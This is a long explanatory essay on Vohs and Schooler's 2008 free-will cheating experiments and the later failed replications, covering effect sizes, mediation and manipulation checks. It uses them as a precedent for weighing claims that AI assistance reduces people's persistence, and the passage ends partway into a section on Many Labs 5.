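# What failed replications of free-will-belief studies teach about predicting AI's effects on human motivation

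## What the free-will studies asked and why AI raises a similar question

Most people believe in free will, the idea that people can choose and control what they do. Since 2008, psychologists have run experiments to find out what happens when someone argues people out of this belief. Vohs and Schooler's *The Value of Believing in Free Will* reported the first two, both small, in which students cheated more after reading arguments against free will. The findings raised a worry, which soon spread beyond psychology, that people behave worse when they hear that they lack free will.

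Artificial intelligence has raised a similar worry, that people who live with capable AI will stop trying to do things themselves. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve problems with an AI assistant and then without it. They concluded that people who get this help become worse at the task and "also stop trying". The free-will research is a useful precedent because it also began with a plausible idea and striking early results, and most of the larger replications then failed.

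The two worries also share some psychology. Vohs and Schooler drew on research on effort, including an experiment by Mueller and Dweck with ten-year-olds. Mueller and Dweck told some of the children that they had done well on a first task because they were intelligent, and others that they had done well because they had worked hard. After failing a harder task, the children praised for intelligence put less effort into the next one. Vohs and Schooler reasoned that if a weaker sense of control makes people try less, a deterministic view of behaviour might also make them behave worse, perhaps by encouraging a "why bother?" mentality. People who worry about AI's effect on motivation fear much the same mentality, with AI as the cause.

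Philosophers already disagreed about what would happen if many people stopped believing in free will. Saul Smilansky thinks that free will, in the strong sense most people believe in, is an illusion worth preserving. In *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble* (2024), he warns that a ready-made excuse would weaken "the inner pressure to resist temptation". Derk Pereboom, Gregg Caruso and other optimistic sceptics reply that morality and good relationships would survive and that people would punish one another less harshly (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*, 2018).

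### Three links

Each worry depends on three steps: an exposure changes a belief or an experience, that change alters how people behave, and the altered behavior lasts and spreads through a population.

A shopper might read a magazine article claiming that neuroscience has disproved free will and finish it less sure that people control what they do (the first link). That afternoon, a cashier forgets to scan one of her items, and she keeps quiet when she would normally have spoken up (the second). The article matters to society only if she continues to keep quiet in later weeks and many other readers do the same (the third).

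Suppose a student does a week of fractions homework with an AI chatbot that answers at once. Working a problem out by hand starts to feel slow and pointless to her. In class, without the chatbot, she leaves the hard questions blank. The next term, she and her classmates are still giving up early.

Short experiments bear mainly on the first two links. Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, so they don't show what prolonged use would do. Genschow, Protzko and Braem pointed out in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* that earlier work had not established whether even the change in belief outlasts a single session. Vohs and Schooler tried to connect the laboratory to society by citing surveys in which the share of students admitting to using a cheat sheet in an exam rose from 34% in 1969 to 68% in 1989, while people's sense of controlling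 their own outcomes declined over roughly the same decades. They acknowledged that cheating could have risen for many reasons, and two trends moving together over decades are weak evidence that one drives the other.

### Free will, determinism and fatalism

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Fatalism is the view that an outcome will happen no matter what one does. People often confuse the two, but determinism does not imply fatalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains.

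Unlike fatalism, determinism by itself gives nobody a reason to stop trying. In an ancient puzzle, a sick man reasons that if he is fated to recover, he will recover with or without a doctor, and if he is fated to die, no doctor will help, so there is no point in sending for one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that the recovery is fated together with the steps that lead to it, and the man gets well because he sends for the doctor. A determinist can give the same answer, because in a deterministic world a person's effort is among the causes of what happens next.

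The texts used in these experiments have often blurred the line between determinism and fatalism. Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2014) observed in *Measuring and Manipulating Beliefs and Behaviors Associated with Free Will* that the usual passages combine determinism with suggestions that fatalism is true and that conscious experience is irrelevant. If readers try less hard afterwards, the fatalism alone might be responsible. The worry about AI, insofar as it concerns belief, is also closer to fatalism, because a student can think "the machine will do this better however hard I work" without having any opinion about the laws of nature.

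The argument that determinism rules out free will is that acting freely requires having been able to do otherwise, and if determinism is true, nobody can do otherwise. Compatibilists, who think that free will and determinism can both be real, reject one premise or the other. In the older version of compatibilism, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, freedom means doing what one wants without being impeded. Giving money to a friend is then free and handing it over at knifepoint is not, and that difference exists even in a deterministic world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) raises the difficulty that a person who is hallucinating may do exactly what she wants, unimpeded, and still not seem free. Some later compatibilists deny that the relevant kind of freedom requires an ability to do otherwise.

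PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that 59% of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. Another 19% favoured libertarianism, the view that people have free will and determinism is false, and 11% favoured the view that there is no free will.

Ordinary people's beliefs about free will are harder to establish. Lam and Yeung (2025), in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants and concluded that ordinary people, especially educated Americans, take free will to be the ability to choose by one's own goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free from constraint. They could not settle whether people also think free will requires determinism to be false. Schooler and colleagues also found mixed evidence on this question. On their questionnaire, belief in free will and belief in determinism were uncorrelated, which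 suggests that people see the two as compatible. Yet in one sample of 330 people, 79% agreed that free will means being able to choose differently even if everything leading up to the choice were exactly the same, which suggests the opposite. So a text that persuades readers of determinism may not weaken their belief in free will, and experimenters have to measure the two beliefs separately.

### Beliefs about control, and what counts as trying

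Psychologists were studying beliefs about control long before 2008, including two that are easy to confuse with belief in free will. Locus of control is whether a person credits outcomes to herself or to outside forces such as luck and powerful people. Self-efficacy is confidence that one can do a given task. In *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022) treat belief in free will as a broader attitude about whether people have real choices.

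A person can hold one of these three beliefs strongly and the others weakly. A learner driver may be certain that people choose freely, think that passing the test depends mostly on the examiner's mood, and doubt that she can park in reverse. Evidence about one belief is therefore weak evidence about the others. The long decline that Vohs and Schooler cited was in locus of control, so it cannot show that belief in free will had fallen. Similarly, a chatbot that outperforms its user might well lower her self-efficacy at a task without changing her belief in free will.

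Terms related to motivation also need careful definitions. Motivation is the wish to do something, whatever the reason, and intrinsic motivation is the wish to do it because it is interesting or enjoyable. Effort is how much work a person puts into doing it. Persistence is continuing with a difficult task when one could stop. Agency is the capacity to form one's own aims and act on them effectively. It differs from the feeling of being in control, which a person can have even when an app makes most of her decisions without her noticing.

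Motivation, persistence and agency do not rise and fall together. Someone who badly needs money can persist for hours at work that doesn't interest her. Someone else may drop a tedious task early to get on with a project she cares about, and lose no agency. The distinction matters for interpreting Liu and colleagues' withdrawal test, in which people get AI help, lose it, and are then measured working alone. Participants could press a button to skip any problem, and they knew that wrong answers carried no penalty. Liu and colleagues call skipping a clear measure of both motivation and persistence, independent of ability. Skipping is a fair measure of persistence, but inferring motivation from it takes a further step, since a person may also skip because she has no idea how to begin and sees no point in guessing. News coverage tends to describe the effect as a loss of motivation, as in Live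 Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*, whose headline refers to AI assistance eroding "your motivation".

### How to read an experiment

In an invented example to introduce the statistics, sixteen people work on a hard puzzle for as long as they like. Beforehand, eight read a passage about sugar beet and eight read one arguing that free will is an illusion. The choice of passage is the manipulation, the term for what experimenters vary between groups. In an AI study, the manipulation might be access to a chatbot.

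| Passage | Minutes before giving up | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar beet | 6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 14 | 10 |
| Against free will | 4, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 12 | 8 |

The second group gave up two minutes sooner on average. To compare this with results from other tasks, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average and is about 2.45 minutes here. The result, 2 ÷ 2.45 = 0.82, is the effect size, written *d* (or *g* when corrected for small samples). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

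The *p*-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this big if the passage had no effect. Here it is about 0.12. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when *p* is below 0.05, so this difference is not significant, even though it is large. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 4.6 minutes, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a huge one. Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in 95 of every 100 studies. With 32 people in each group and the same averages and spread, the interval would shrink to between 0.8 and 3.2 minutes and *p* would drop to about 0.002.

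Statistical power is the chance that a study will produce a significant result when the effect is real. If the true effect were 0.82, the sixteen-person study would detect it about one time in three. If it were 0.2, the chance would be about one in fifteen, only slightly higher than the one in twenty expected by chance if there were no effect. A non-significant result from such a small study therefore provides almost no evidence either way.

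Small studies can also overstate effects. With eight people per group, a difference has to exceed 2.6 minutes, more than a full standard deviation, to count as significant. If journals publish only significant results, the small studies they publish will report large effects whatever the true size of the effect. Researchers who pool many experiments in a meta-analysis check whether smaller studies report larger effects, a pattern called a small-study effect. One safeguard is preregistration, a public record of the hypotheses and planned analysis made before the data are in. Another is to decide beforehand on the smallest effect of interest, the smallest that would matter in practice. If that were half a minute on the puzzle, a *d* of about 0.2, the researcher would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

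An effect is even harder to detect when it works through an intermediate step. Suppose a passage lowers belief in free will by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of lost belief lowers persistence by 0.3 standard deviations. If the passage affects persistence only through belief, it lowers persistence by 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06 standard deviations. Even though both links are real in this example, a study would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the effect.

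The table doesn't show whether the passage changed anyone's belief. Testing that requires a manipulation check, which measures whether the manipulation changed what it was meant to change. Vohs and Schooler used a questionnaire about free will. If both groups had given up at the same time but their questionnaire scores differed, the passage would have changed belief, and the effect of belief on persistence would be in doubt. If their scores were also the same, the experiment would not have tested whether belief affects persistence.

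Other researchers may then repeat the work. A direct replication keeps as close as possible to the original method, with the same passages and puzzle. A conceptual replication tests the same idea in a different way, such as by having people write about times when they had little choice and then timing how long they stay at a dull job. Seto (2026) argues in *Belief in Free Will* that the field needs both. A well-powered direct replication that fails casts serious doubt on the original finding. A failed conceptual replication is weaker evidence against it, because a defender can always attribute the failure to the new method.

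Genschow, Cracco and colleagues listed three possible explanations for the failed replications. The replications may have missed a real effect. The texts used to change belief in free will may not change it at all, in which case the early successes were false positives. Or the texts may change belief without changing behavior. A large study with a good manipulation check can distinguish these explanations, unlike a small study without one.

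## The 2008 cheating experiments

Vohs and Schooler published two experiments in *Psychological Science* in January 2008. They tested whether people behave less honestly after reading arguments against free will, a question they said nobody had yet studied empirically. In both experiments, students read a text, filled in a questionnaire about free will, and then had a chance to cheat in a way they thought nobody could trace.

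### Experiment 1: answers on the screen

Thirty undergraduates, tested individually, each read one of two passages from *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, a 1994 book by Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. In one, Crick argues that free will is an illusion, a side effect of how the mind is built, and that most scientists now recognise this. The other comes from a chapter on consciousness and doesn't mention free will. The students then completed the Free Will and Determinism scale, to check whether the passage had affected their belief in free will, and a mood questionnaire.

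The students then did twenty sums in their heads, such as 1 + 8 + 18 − 12 + 19 − 7 + 17 − 2 + 8 − 4. The experimenter said that a glitch in the program would make each answer appear while they were still working, unless they pressed the space bar after the problem came up. The experimenter added that nobody would know whether they had pressed it, but that they should solve the sums honestly. The glitch was invented, and the computer counted the presses. Vohs and Schooler subtracted the presses from 20, so a student who never pressed the space bar got the maximum cheating score.

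| Average (standard deviation) | Passage against free will | Passage on consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 13.6 (2.66) | 16.8 (2.67) |
| Cheating score, out of 20 | 14.00 (4.17) | 9.67 (5.58) |

The difference in cheating was large. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020) calculated an effect size of *d* = 0.88 from the printed averages because the original article gave no effect sizes. Students who believed less in free will also tended to cheat more, with a correlation of −.53 (on a scale from −1 to 1). Mood did not differ between the groups.

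The results on the questionnaire's other subscales don't fit well with the article's subtitle, *Encouraging a Belief in Determinism Increases Cheating*. Crick's passage lowered belief in free will, but it did not detectably raise belief in fate or agreement that scientific causes such as genes and upbringing determine behaviour. The fate result is weak evidence against the suspicion that fatalism in the text caused the increase in cheating, though with so few students the study could easily have missed a modest shift.

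The weakest part of the design is the definition of cheating. A student who never pressed the space bar was counted as cheating on every sum, whether she meant to use the answers, forgot to press it or couldn't be bothered. The program could not detect whether she copied the answer or worked out the sum anyway. Even the control group, who had read about consciousness, let the answer appear on nearly half the sums. That is a high rate for a control group, and some of it may have been inattention. Vohs and Schooler acknowledged that the passage might have made students passive rather than immoral, in which case the result would be about lost motivation.

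Readers of the article also had little to go on if they wanted to judge or repeat the experiment. Vohs and Schooler had run it in 2003, and when the Rotterdam psychologist Rolf Zwaan and his students set out to repeat it a decade later, Vohs no longer remembered every detail. Zwaan (2013) did learn from her that the participants were University of Utah students, about half of them active in the Mormon Church. Zwaan thought this worth a mention in the article, since free will matters to Mormons. (Education Week's summary of Vohs and Schooler had placed the students at the University of British Columbia.)

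Vohs and Schooler gave no figures on how many students believed the glitch story. In 2014, Schooler and colleagues disclosed that the experimenters had presented the reading and the test as two separate studies, which the 2008 article does not mention. This precaution makes it harder for students to guess that the passage is supposed to affect how they act on the test, so anyone repeating the experiment from the article alone would have left out a step that may affect the results.

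### Rechecking the first result

The printed numbers for cheating don't fit together. The check below is new arithmetic, not taken from any published critique.

Vohs and Schooler reported *t* = 3.04 for the difference in cheating. A *t*-value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, which measures how far such a difference typically strays by chance. They did not print the group sizes, so the calculation assumes fifteen students in each:

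- Combined standard deviation: √((4.17² + 5.58²) ÷ 2) = 4.93
- Standard error: 4.93 × √(1/15 + 1/15) = 1.80
- *t* = (14.00 − 9.67) ÷ 1.80 = 2.41

A *t* of 2.41 corresponds to a *p*-value of about .02, and a *t* of 3.04 to about .005. Unequal groups don't explain the gap, because no split of 30 people gives a *t* above about 2.44. The same method applied to the belief scores gives 3.29, almost exactly the 3.28 in the article. So each group probably did have fifteen people, and the error is probably in the cheating figures, where one of the averages, one of the standard deviations or the *t*-value may be a misprint.

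If the averages and standard deviations are correct, the result is still statistically significant but weaker than it looked. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from less than one sum to eight.

Published discussions of the study do not seem to mention this mismatch. Nadelhoffer and colleagues gave a figure of 0.88, which is what a *t* of 2.4 implies, but did not remark on the mismatch there. In *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 136)*, a critical review of the study on the replication blog Replication Index, the reviewer assumed fifteen students per group and repeated the *t* of 3.04 without recalculating it.

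### Experiment 2: students who paid themselves

For the second experiment, Vohs and Schooler wanted a form of cheating that required action. They recruited 122 undergraduates, discarded the data from three, and randomly assigned participants to five conditions, three of which made cheating possible.

In those three conditions, students arrived in groups of two to five and worked in separate booths. Each student had a booklet of fifteen statements and thought about each statement for a minute, until a recorded voice told them to turn the page. The determinism booklet included "Ultimately, we are biological computers", and the free-will booklet included "Avoiding temptation requires that I exert my free will". The neutral booklet contained facts such as the number of countries that grow sugar cane and sugar beet. The students then filled in the same questionnaires as in Experiment 1.

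The experimenter handed out fifteen reading, mathematics and logic problems from practice tests for American graduate-school admission and promised a dollar for each correct answer. Then she looked at her phone and said she had to go to a meeting. She told the students to work for up to fifteen minutes, mark their own tests, take their pay from an envelope of dollar coins and shred their answer sheets. She waited outside the room to explain the deception as they left.

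In the remaining two conditions, students came alone, and the experimenter marked their tests and paid them. Some of these students read the determinism statements first, to check whether the statements made people better at the problems. The payments below are Replication Index's approximate readings of the article's chart.

| Statements read | Who marked the test | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
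| Determinism | Student | $10.50 |
| Free will | Student | $7.20 |
| Neutral | Student | $7.30 |
| Determinism | Experimenter | $7.00 |
| None | Experimenter | $7.50 |

The students who read about determinism and paid themselves took about $3 more than any other group. The determinism statements had not improved performance when the experimenter did the marking, so cheating is the natural explanation. The other students who paid themselves took no more than honest marking would have given them, so there is no sign that they cheated. The free-will statements raised belief in free will above the neutral group's level, but the two groups took almost the same amount, so the stronger belief did not make students more honest.

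Shredding the tests made the students feel safe, but it also kept the experimenters from knowing how much each student took. They could only divide the number of coins missing from each group's envelope by the number of people in the group. Vohs and Schooler conceded that perhaps only one or two people in each group had cheated. Even one cheater could raise a group's average considerably. If three students have each solved seven problems and one of them claims all fifteen, the average payment rises from $7 to $9.67.

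Group averages also cause trouble for the statistics, because people in the same group are not independent data points. They share a single payment figure, and if one of them scoops up a handful of coins, the others may notice and follow. The article as printed nevertheless treated all 119 students as separate observations. It reported an overall test of *F*(4,114) = 5.68, *p* < .01. (An *F* test asks whether several averages differ by more than chance would produce, and the second number in brackets is the number of data points minus the number of conditions.)

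In a corrected version on the website of Vohs's business school, Vohs and Schooler give *F*(4,67) = 2.30, *p* = .068. This implies 72 data points instead of 119, which makes sense if each group now counts once. The 46 students who came alone would supply one data point each, and the 73 who came in groups would supply 26, one for each group of about three. The overall test is no longer significant at the usual threshold of .05.

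Vohs and Schooler's case therefore rests on a planned contrast between the self-paid determinism condition and the other four combined. Its *t* value was 4.48 in the printed article and is 2.68 (*p* = .01) in the corrected version. Researchers may reasonably rely on such a contrast even when the overall test is not significant, provided they chose it before seeing the data. The article's hypothesis predicts this pattern, but without a preregistration readers cannot check when the researchers chose the contrast. The contrast also mixes group averages with payments to individual students. Averages vary less than individual payments, but the standard test assumes similar variation in every condition.

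The correction was not widely publicized. Replication Index quotes a team that had planned to repeat Experiment 2 but learned from the authors that its true effect was smaller than reported, "although the overall conclusion remained the same". The team chose Experiment 1 instead. A comment under Zwaan's post, apparently by Zwaan, complains that the error "was never corrected".

Even the corrected version contains a figure that cannot be right. It reports *t* = 12.54 for the 3-point gap in belief between the free-will and neutral groups, but only *t* = 3.52 for the larger 4.5-point gap between the neutral and determinism groups. This error does not undermine the manipulation check, because the averages still show a sizeable drop in belief after the determinism statements.

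### Whether belief caused the cheating

Vohs and Schooler claimed that their texts increased cheating by weakening belief in free will, which would connect the first link (exposure changes belief) to the second (changed belief alters conduct). They supported this with a mediation analysis, which tests statistically whether an effect runs through an intermediate step. The analysis used both the text each student had read and the student's belief score to predict cheating. In both experiments, the belief score still predicted cheating, but the text no longer did.

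This would be good evidence if the experimenters had assigned people to levels of belief, but they assigned only the texts. Students still differed in belief for their own reasons, and those reasons may also affect cheating. For instance, someone who makes excuses for herself might both doubt free will and cheat, without the doubt causing the cheating. A commenter on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog made the related point that people might adopt whichever view of free will makes their behaviour look best.

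The correlation of −.53 in Experiment 1 is open to the same objection. Crick's passage may have lowered belief and separately made students passive. In that case, pooling the two groups would produce a correlation of about −.2, based on the published averages and standard deviations, even if belief had no influence on cheating. The rest of the correlation comes from differences among students who read the same passage, and the experimenters did not create those differences.

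The analysis of Experiment 2 has another defect. Vohs and Schooler had a belief score for each student but only an average payment for each group, so they matched 73 belief scores with about 26 payments. If one student in a group of three took all the extra money, the analysis counts the other two as having cheated as well. Their corrected version does not change the resulting correlation (−.47) or the mediation figures.

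The mood questionnaire rules out the simplest alternative, that reading about determinism put people in a bad mood. The texts could still have made students listless, or given them an excuse for cheating that they could use without believing it. Random assignment supports a claim about the texts' effects, subject to the doubts above about sample size and measurement. Showing that belief was responsible would take different evidence, such as finding, across several texts, that those which change belief more also change cheating more.

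### From the laboratory to society

Vohs and Schooler's conclusions went well beyond what two laboratory experiments could show. They wrote that their findings raised "the genuine concern" that spreading a deterministic worldview would encourage cheating, and that if such messages make people less ethical, finding ways of "insulating the public against this danger becomes imperative". They also acknowledged that they had measured only modest misdeeds, and that doubts about free will might have good effects too, such as more compassion for the mentally ill and less desire for retribution.

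In a book chapter with the psychologist Azim Shariff, they wrote that people might move from "nothing is controllable" to "everything is permitted", and that a scientific repudiation of free will "may encourage debauched behavior". These predictions concern the third link, whether changed conduct lasts and spreads, but neither experiment followed participants beyond a single session.

In its press release *Destined to Cheat?*, the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, left out most of the caution. It called the first experiment's results clear and the second's "just as robust". It also presented the research as the first scientific look at "fatalistic beliefs" and unethical behaviour, although the students' scores for belief in fate had not changed in either experiment. It reported that people with a stronger belief in free will were less likely to steal, which makes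 it less clear that the free-will statements had made no difference.

Journalists mostly followed the researchers' lead. Jarrett's *Morality under threat as science debunks our sense of freewill* (2008), written for the British Psychological Society, described the experiments accurately but repeated the call to insulate the public without questioning it. *Another failure to replicate a much-cited study on free will and cheating* (2015), a post on Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, reproduces a New York Times review of the coverage. A writer in Psychology Today had suggested that weaker belief in free will might also make people "exercise less and drink more", which neither experiment had tested. The Times's own 2008 story was more careful, reporting that the researchers had warned against reading too much into the results.

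The study was also cited in a debate among philosophers and scientists about whether to tell the public that free will is an illusion. In Why Evolution Is True's *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating?* (2013), Coyne quotes the science writer John Horgan, who cited the experiment against him and concluded that merely encountering the idea that we are not responsible for our actions "can make us behave badly". Coyne, a determinist, replied that it is condescending to suppress a truth because it might have bad effects. A friend he quotes in the later post argued that even if the effect is real, the remedy is to explain why people still shouldn't behave badly if determinism is true. That is a fair objection to shielding the public from the idea, but it doesn't settle whether the effect exists.

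Barely two months after *Psychological Science* published the experiments, *Don't Forget About Me* (2008), an essay on the website Naturalism.Org, argued that Vohs and Schooler had confused having causes with having no control, and that only the idea of having no control is demoralising. The essay proposes giving students texts that reject free will in the strong sense but explain why people remain responsible for what they do. Such an experiment could help separate the effect of determinism from that of feeling powerless, which Crick's passage alone could not do.

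Vohs and Schooler's 2008 study continued to spread despite this. In *The World without Free Will*, Shariff and Vohs (2014) asked Scientific American readers what would happen to a society whose members doubted that they consciously control their actions, and told them that recent studies linked such doubt to less ethical behaviour. The Times counted 341 citations of the 2008 study in 2015, and Nadelhoffer and colleagues counted 850 in 2020, although all three replications listed in the FORRT database had failed.

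## Attempts to repeat the cheating result

Two of the three failed replications in the FORRT database report the same data, and the database omits several other attempts. Between 2013 and 2020, at least six teams, one of which included Vohs and Schooler, tested whether people cheat more after reading arguments against free will. Some teams closely copied Vohs and Schooler's 2008 procedure, while others used a different test of honesty.

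### Small repetitions of Experiment 1

In 2013, Zwaan and his students repeated Experiment 1 with 150 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. His first impression was that the experiment might well work. People who read Crick's passage against free will cheated on an average of 4.53 of the twenty sums, and people who read his passage on consciousness cheated on 5.97. The difference was in the opposite direction from the original result and was not significant (*p* = .158). The passage against free will also did not lower belief in free will (25.90 against 25.11 on an updated questionnaire). The correlation between belief and cheating was .03, whereas Vohs and Schooler had found −.53.

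Participants' belief in free will did not change, so this result can't show whether losing that belief makes people cheat. It does count against the simpler claim that reading a page of Crick's writing is enough to make them cheat.

Zwaan's group then repeated the experiment in a laboratory. A comment under Zwaan's second post on the subject, evidently by Zwaan, gives average cheating scores of 3.77 after the passage against free will and 2.93 after the other one (*p* = .38), a difference of *d* = 0.23 in the predicted direction. With 60 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.7, which is compatible with a modest effect but not with the original 0.88. *Psychological Science* rejected the group's submission, which both original authors had reviewed.

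The Open Science Collaboration, a project that tried to repeat 100 published psychology studies, also chose Experiment 1. Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla ran it for the project with 58 people and found no significant difference in cheating (*t* = 0.77, *p* = .44), as Replication Index reports. The gap was about 0.2 standard deviations. Nadelhoffer and colleagues report that the replication also failed to shift belief in free will. A study of this size would detect the original effect of 0.88 about nine times in ten, so the result is good evidence against an effect that large. It is poor evidence against a small effect, because the study would detect an effect of 0.2 only about one time in nine.

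### The original authors' later results

Vohs and Schooler had meanwhile run new experiments with two philosophers, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Eddy Nahmias. Their 2014 chapter is candid about how these went. Schooler and colleagues reported three tests of cheating, with mixed results:

- At the University of Minnesota, 59 people read one of five texts and then reported their own die rolls. Statements in favour of free will marginally reduced cheating, whereas in 2008 only the statements against it had made a difference.
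- In an online experiment with 184 people, those who read a newspaper article against free will by Jerry Coyne spent less than the required ten minutes on a set of anagrams. This was the only clear success.
- In another online experiment, 414 people guessed coin flips and reported whether they had been right, expecting money for each correct guess. Crick's passage did not significantly increase cheating.

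Schooler and colleagues counted leaving the anagrams early as cheating, but leaving early could equally reflect a lack of persistence, as could the space-bar result in 2008.

They concluded that the effects were "more fickle and difficult to measure than we had originally anticipated". They kept the idea, noting that some of their experiments had worked and citing a conference poster that reported two further successes. They suggested that the strength of the text and the way experimenters introduce it might explain the inconsistency. Schooler later co-wrote the meta-analysis *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, which describes a record of "successful experiments and unsuccessful replications".

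### Belief falls, stealing stays the same

Most of these attempts had failed at the first step, which was to weaken people's belief in free will by having them read a text. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) succeeded at this step in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*. They had 1,080 people on Mechanical Turk read fifteen statements and rewrite them in their own words. Some read deterministic statements based on those in the 2008 study, and others read neutral facts. On a slider from 0 to 100, agreement with "I have free will" averaged 66.8 after the deterministic statements and 82.6 after the neutral ones, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations.

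A third of the participants then had a chance to steal. The instructions told them they could raise their own pay by taking up to a dollar from another worker, who would never learn their identity. The two groups took almost the same amount, differing by 0.08 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.29).

This is a conceptual replication, and its task differs from cheating on a test in ways that could matter. The experimenters openly offered stealing as a way to earn a bonus, so some people may have treated it as part of a game. Others may have doubted that the second worker existed.

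It is also unclear how far belief fell. On a five-item questionnaire about free will, the same two groups differed by only 0.21 standard deviations. Someone who has just written out fifteen statements against free will may move a slider to match them without changing her mind, or the questionnaire may be too insensitive to detect a real change. Both explanations are a problem for defenders of the 2008 result. Either belief fell a good deal and stealing did not rise, as the slider suggests, or even writing out fifteen statements hardly changes what people believe, as the questionnaire suggests.

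### Five studies with larger samples

Nadelhoffer and colleagues made the most thorough attempt, running five online studies and preregistering the last four. They used the two kinds of text from the 2008 paper, Crick's passage and the fifteen statements. In the table, a negative number in the fourth column means the text against free will lowered people's belief in free will, as measured by questionnaire. The last column gives the average number of test problems, out of fifteen, that people claimed to have solved.

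| Study | People | Text | Change in belief (*d*) | Problems claimed: against free will / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | Statements, 30 seconds each | +0.23 | No test |
| 2 | 283 | Crick | −0.01 | 9.52 / 10.34 |
| 3 | 268 | Crick | −0.17 | 9.78 / 10.08 |
| 4 | 804 | Statements, 60 seconds each | −0.13 | No test |
| 5 | 982 | Statements | −0.15 | 9.88 / 10.11 |

Only the changes in belief in Studies 4 and 5 were statistically significant. None of the three differences in claimed scores was significant, and all were opposite to the predicted direction.

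#### Determinism without the loss of free will

Study 1 didn't test cheating, but its result bears directly on the theory. People who read statements such as "Science has demonstrated that free will is an illusion" scored about half a standard deviation higher on scientific determinism than people who read neutral facts (*d* = 0.54). They agreed more with items such as "Your genes determine your future", but their belief in free will was, if anything, slightly stronger.

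In Vohs and Schooler's explanation, a reader accepts that genes and brain activity determine what people do, concludes that she isn't free, and then feels less bound to behave well. The readers in Study 1 took only the first step. They had evidently read the statements and found some persuasive, so inattention is a poor explanation for the failure. Many of them may be compatibilists, which would fit the lack of correlation between belief in determinism and belief in free will on Schooler and colleagues' questionnaire.

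Alternatively, some readers may have given more weight to heredity without considering determinism in the strict sense, in which case nothing had threatened their belief in free will.

The contrast was weaker in the larger studies. When Nadelhoffer and colleagues pooled the three studies that used the statements, scores for scientific determinism rose by only 0.19 standard deviations and belief in free will fell by only 0.11.

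#### The tests of cheating

In Studies 2, 3 and 5, Nadelhoffer and colleagues gave participants fifteen problems from American law-school and graduate-school admission tests, presented as an intelligence test. Participants worked on paper, saw the correct answers and reported their own scores. Nobody could check an individual's reported score, but a group that cheated more should report a higher average.

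The incentive to cheat was weaker than in 2008, when participants got a dollar for each extra answer they claimed. In this study the ten highest scorers won $10 each, so someone with nine correct answers gained nothing by claiming eleven. Experimenters also didn't mark any group's tests for comparison, so it's impossible to tell whether anyone cheated. The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups is still fair, but if few people cheated, the test might miss a difference in the groups' willingness to cheat.

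After Study 2 failed, Nadelhoffer and colleagues wondered whether the passage's influence had worn off while people filled in the questionnaires. In Study 3, people therefore took the test before the questionnaires. Cheating still did not increase, and answers to six questions about business ethics did not change either.

Study 4 used the statements again, showing each for a full minute as in 2008, with a much larger sample. Nadelhoffer and colleagues had decided in advance that 0.20 was the smallest effect of interest. Belief fell by 0.13 on the questionnaire, although a slider like Monroe and colleagues' again showed a larger drop (0.43). From their pooled results, Nadelhoffer and colleagues calculated that an 80% chance of detecting the change on the questionnaire would require more than 1,500 people per group, compared with about fifteen in Experiment 1 in 2008.

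Study 5 put the two halves together. Belief fell slightly, by 0.15 on the questionnaire and 0.29 on the slider, and people did not claim higher scores. Nadelhoffer and colleagues call this compelling evidence that weakening the belief does not increase cheating. (Their prepublication draft misstates the direction of the difference in scores and prints *d* = 0.13. The averages give about 0.07, in the wrong direction for the theory.)

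How compelling it is depends on how much cheating such a small change in belief should have caused. The following estimate is new arithmetic, and it assumes that cheating rises in proportion to lost belief:

- In Experiment 1 in 2008, belief fell by 1.20 standard deviations and cheating rose by 0.88, or about 0.73 per standard deviation of lost belief.
- At that rate, the fall of 0.15 in Study 5 should have raised claimed scores by about 0.11 standard deviations.
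- The 95% confidence interval for the actual change, calculated from the published averages, runs from −0.19 to 0.06.

The interval excludes the 0.11 predicted from the questionnaire and, by a wider margin, the 0.21 predicted from the slider. But a link a third as strong as the one in 2008 would predict only 0.04 from the questionnaire, which is within the interval. Study 5 is therefore good evidence against the relationship that Vohs and Schooler reported, but weak evidence against a much smaller one. Monroe and colleagues' slider result supports the same conclusion. At the 2008 rate, their drop of 0.64 should have raised stealing by 0.47, well above their upper limit of 0.29.

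### Clearer arguments and a better questionnaire

When a replication fails, the original researchers can reply that the new team did it badly. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested that objection. It began with eleven of the Open Science Collaboration's replications whose designs had not resolved the original researchers' concerns. Only one of the eleven had succeeded, and the Collaboration's critics had blamed faulty designs for the failures. For ten of the eleven, teams revised the procedure, had experts review it before collecting data, and then ran the old and revised versions in several laboratories.

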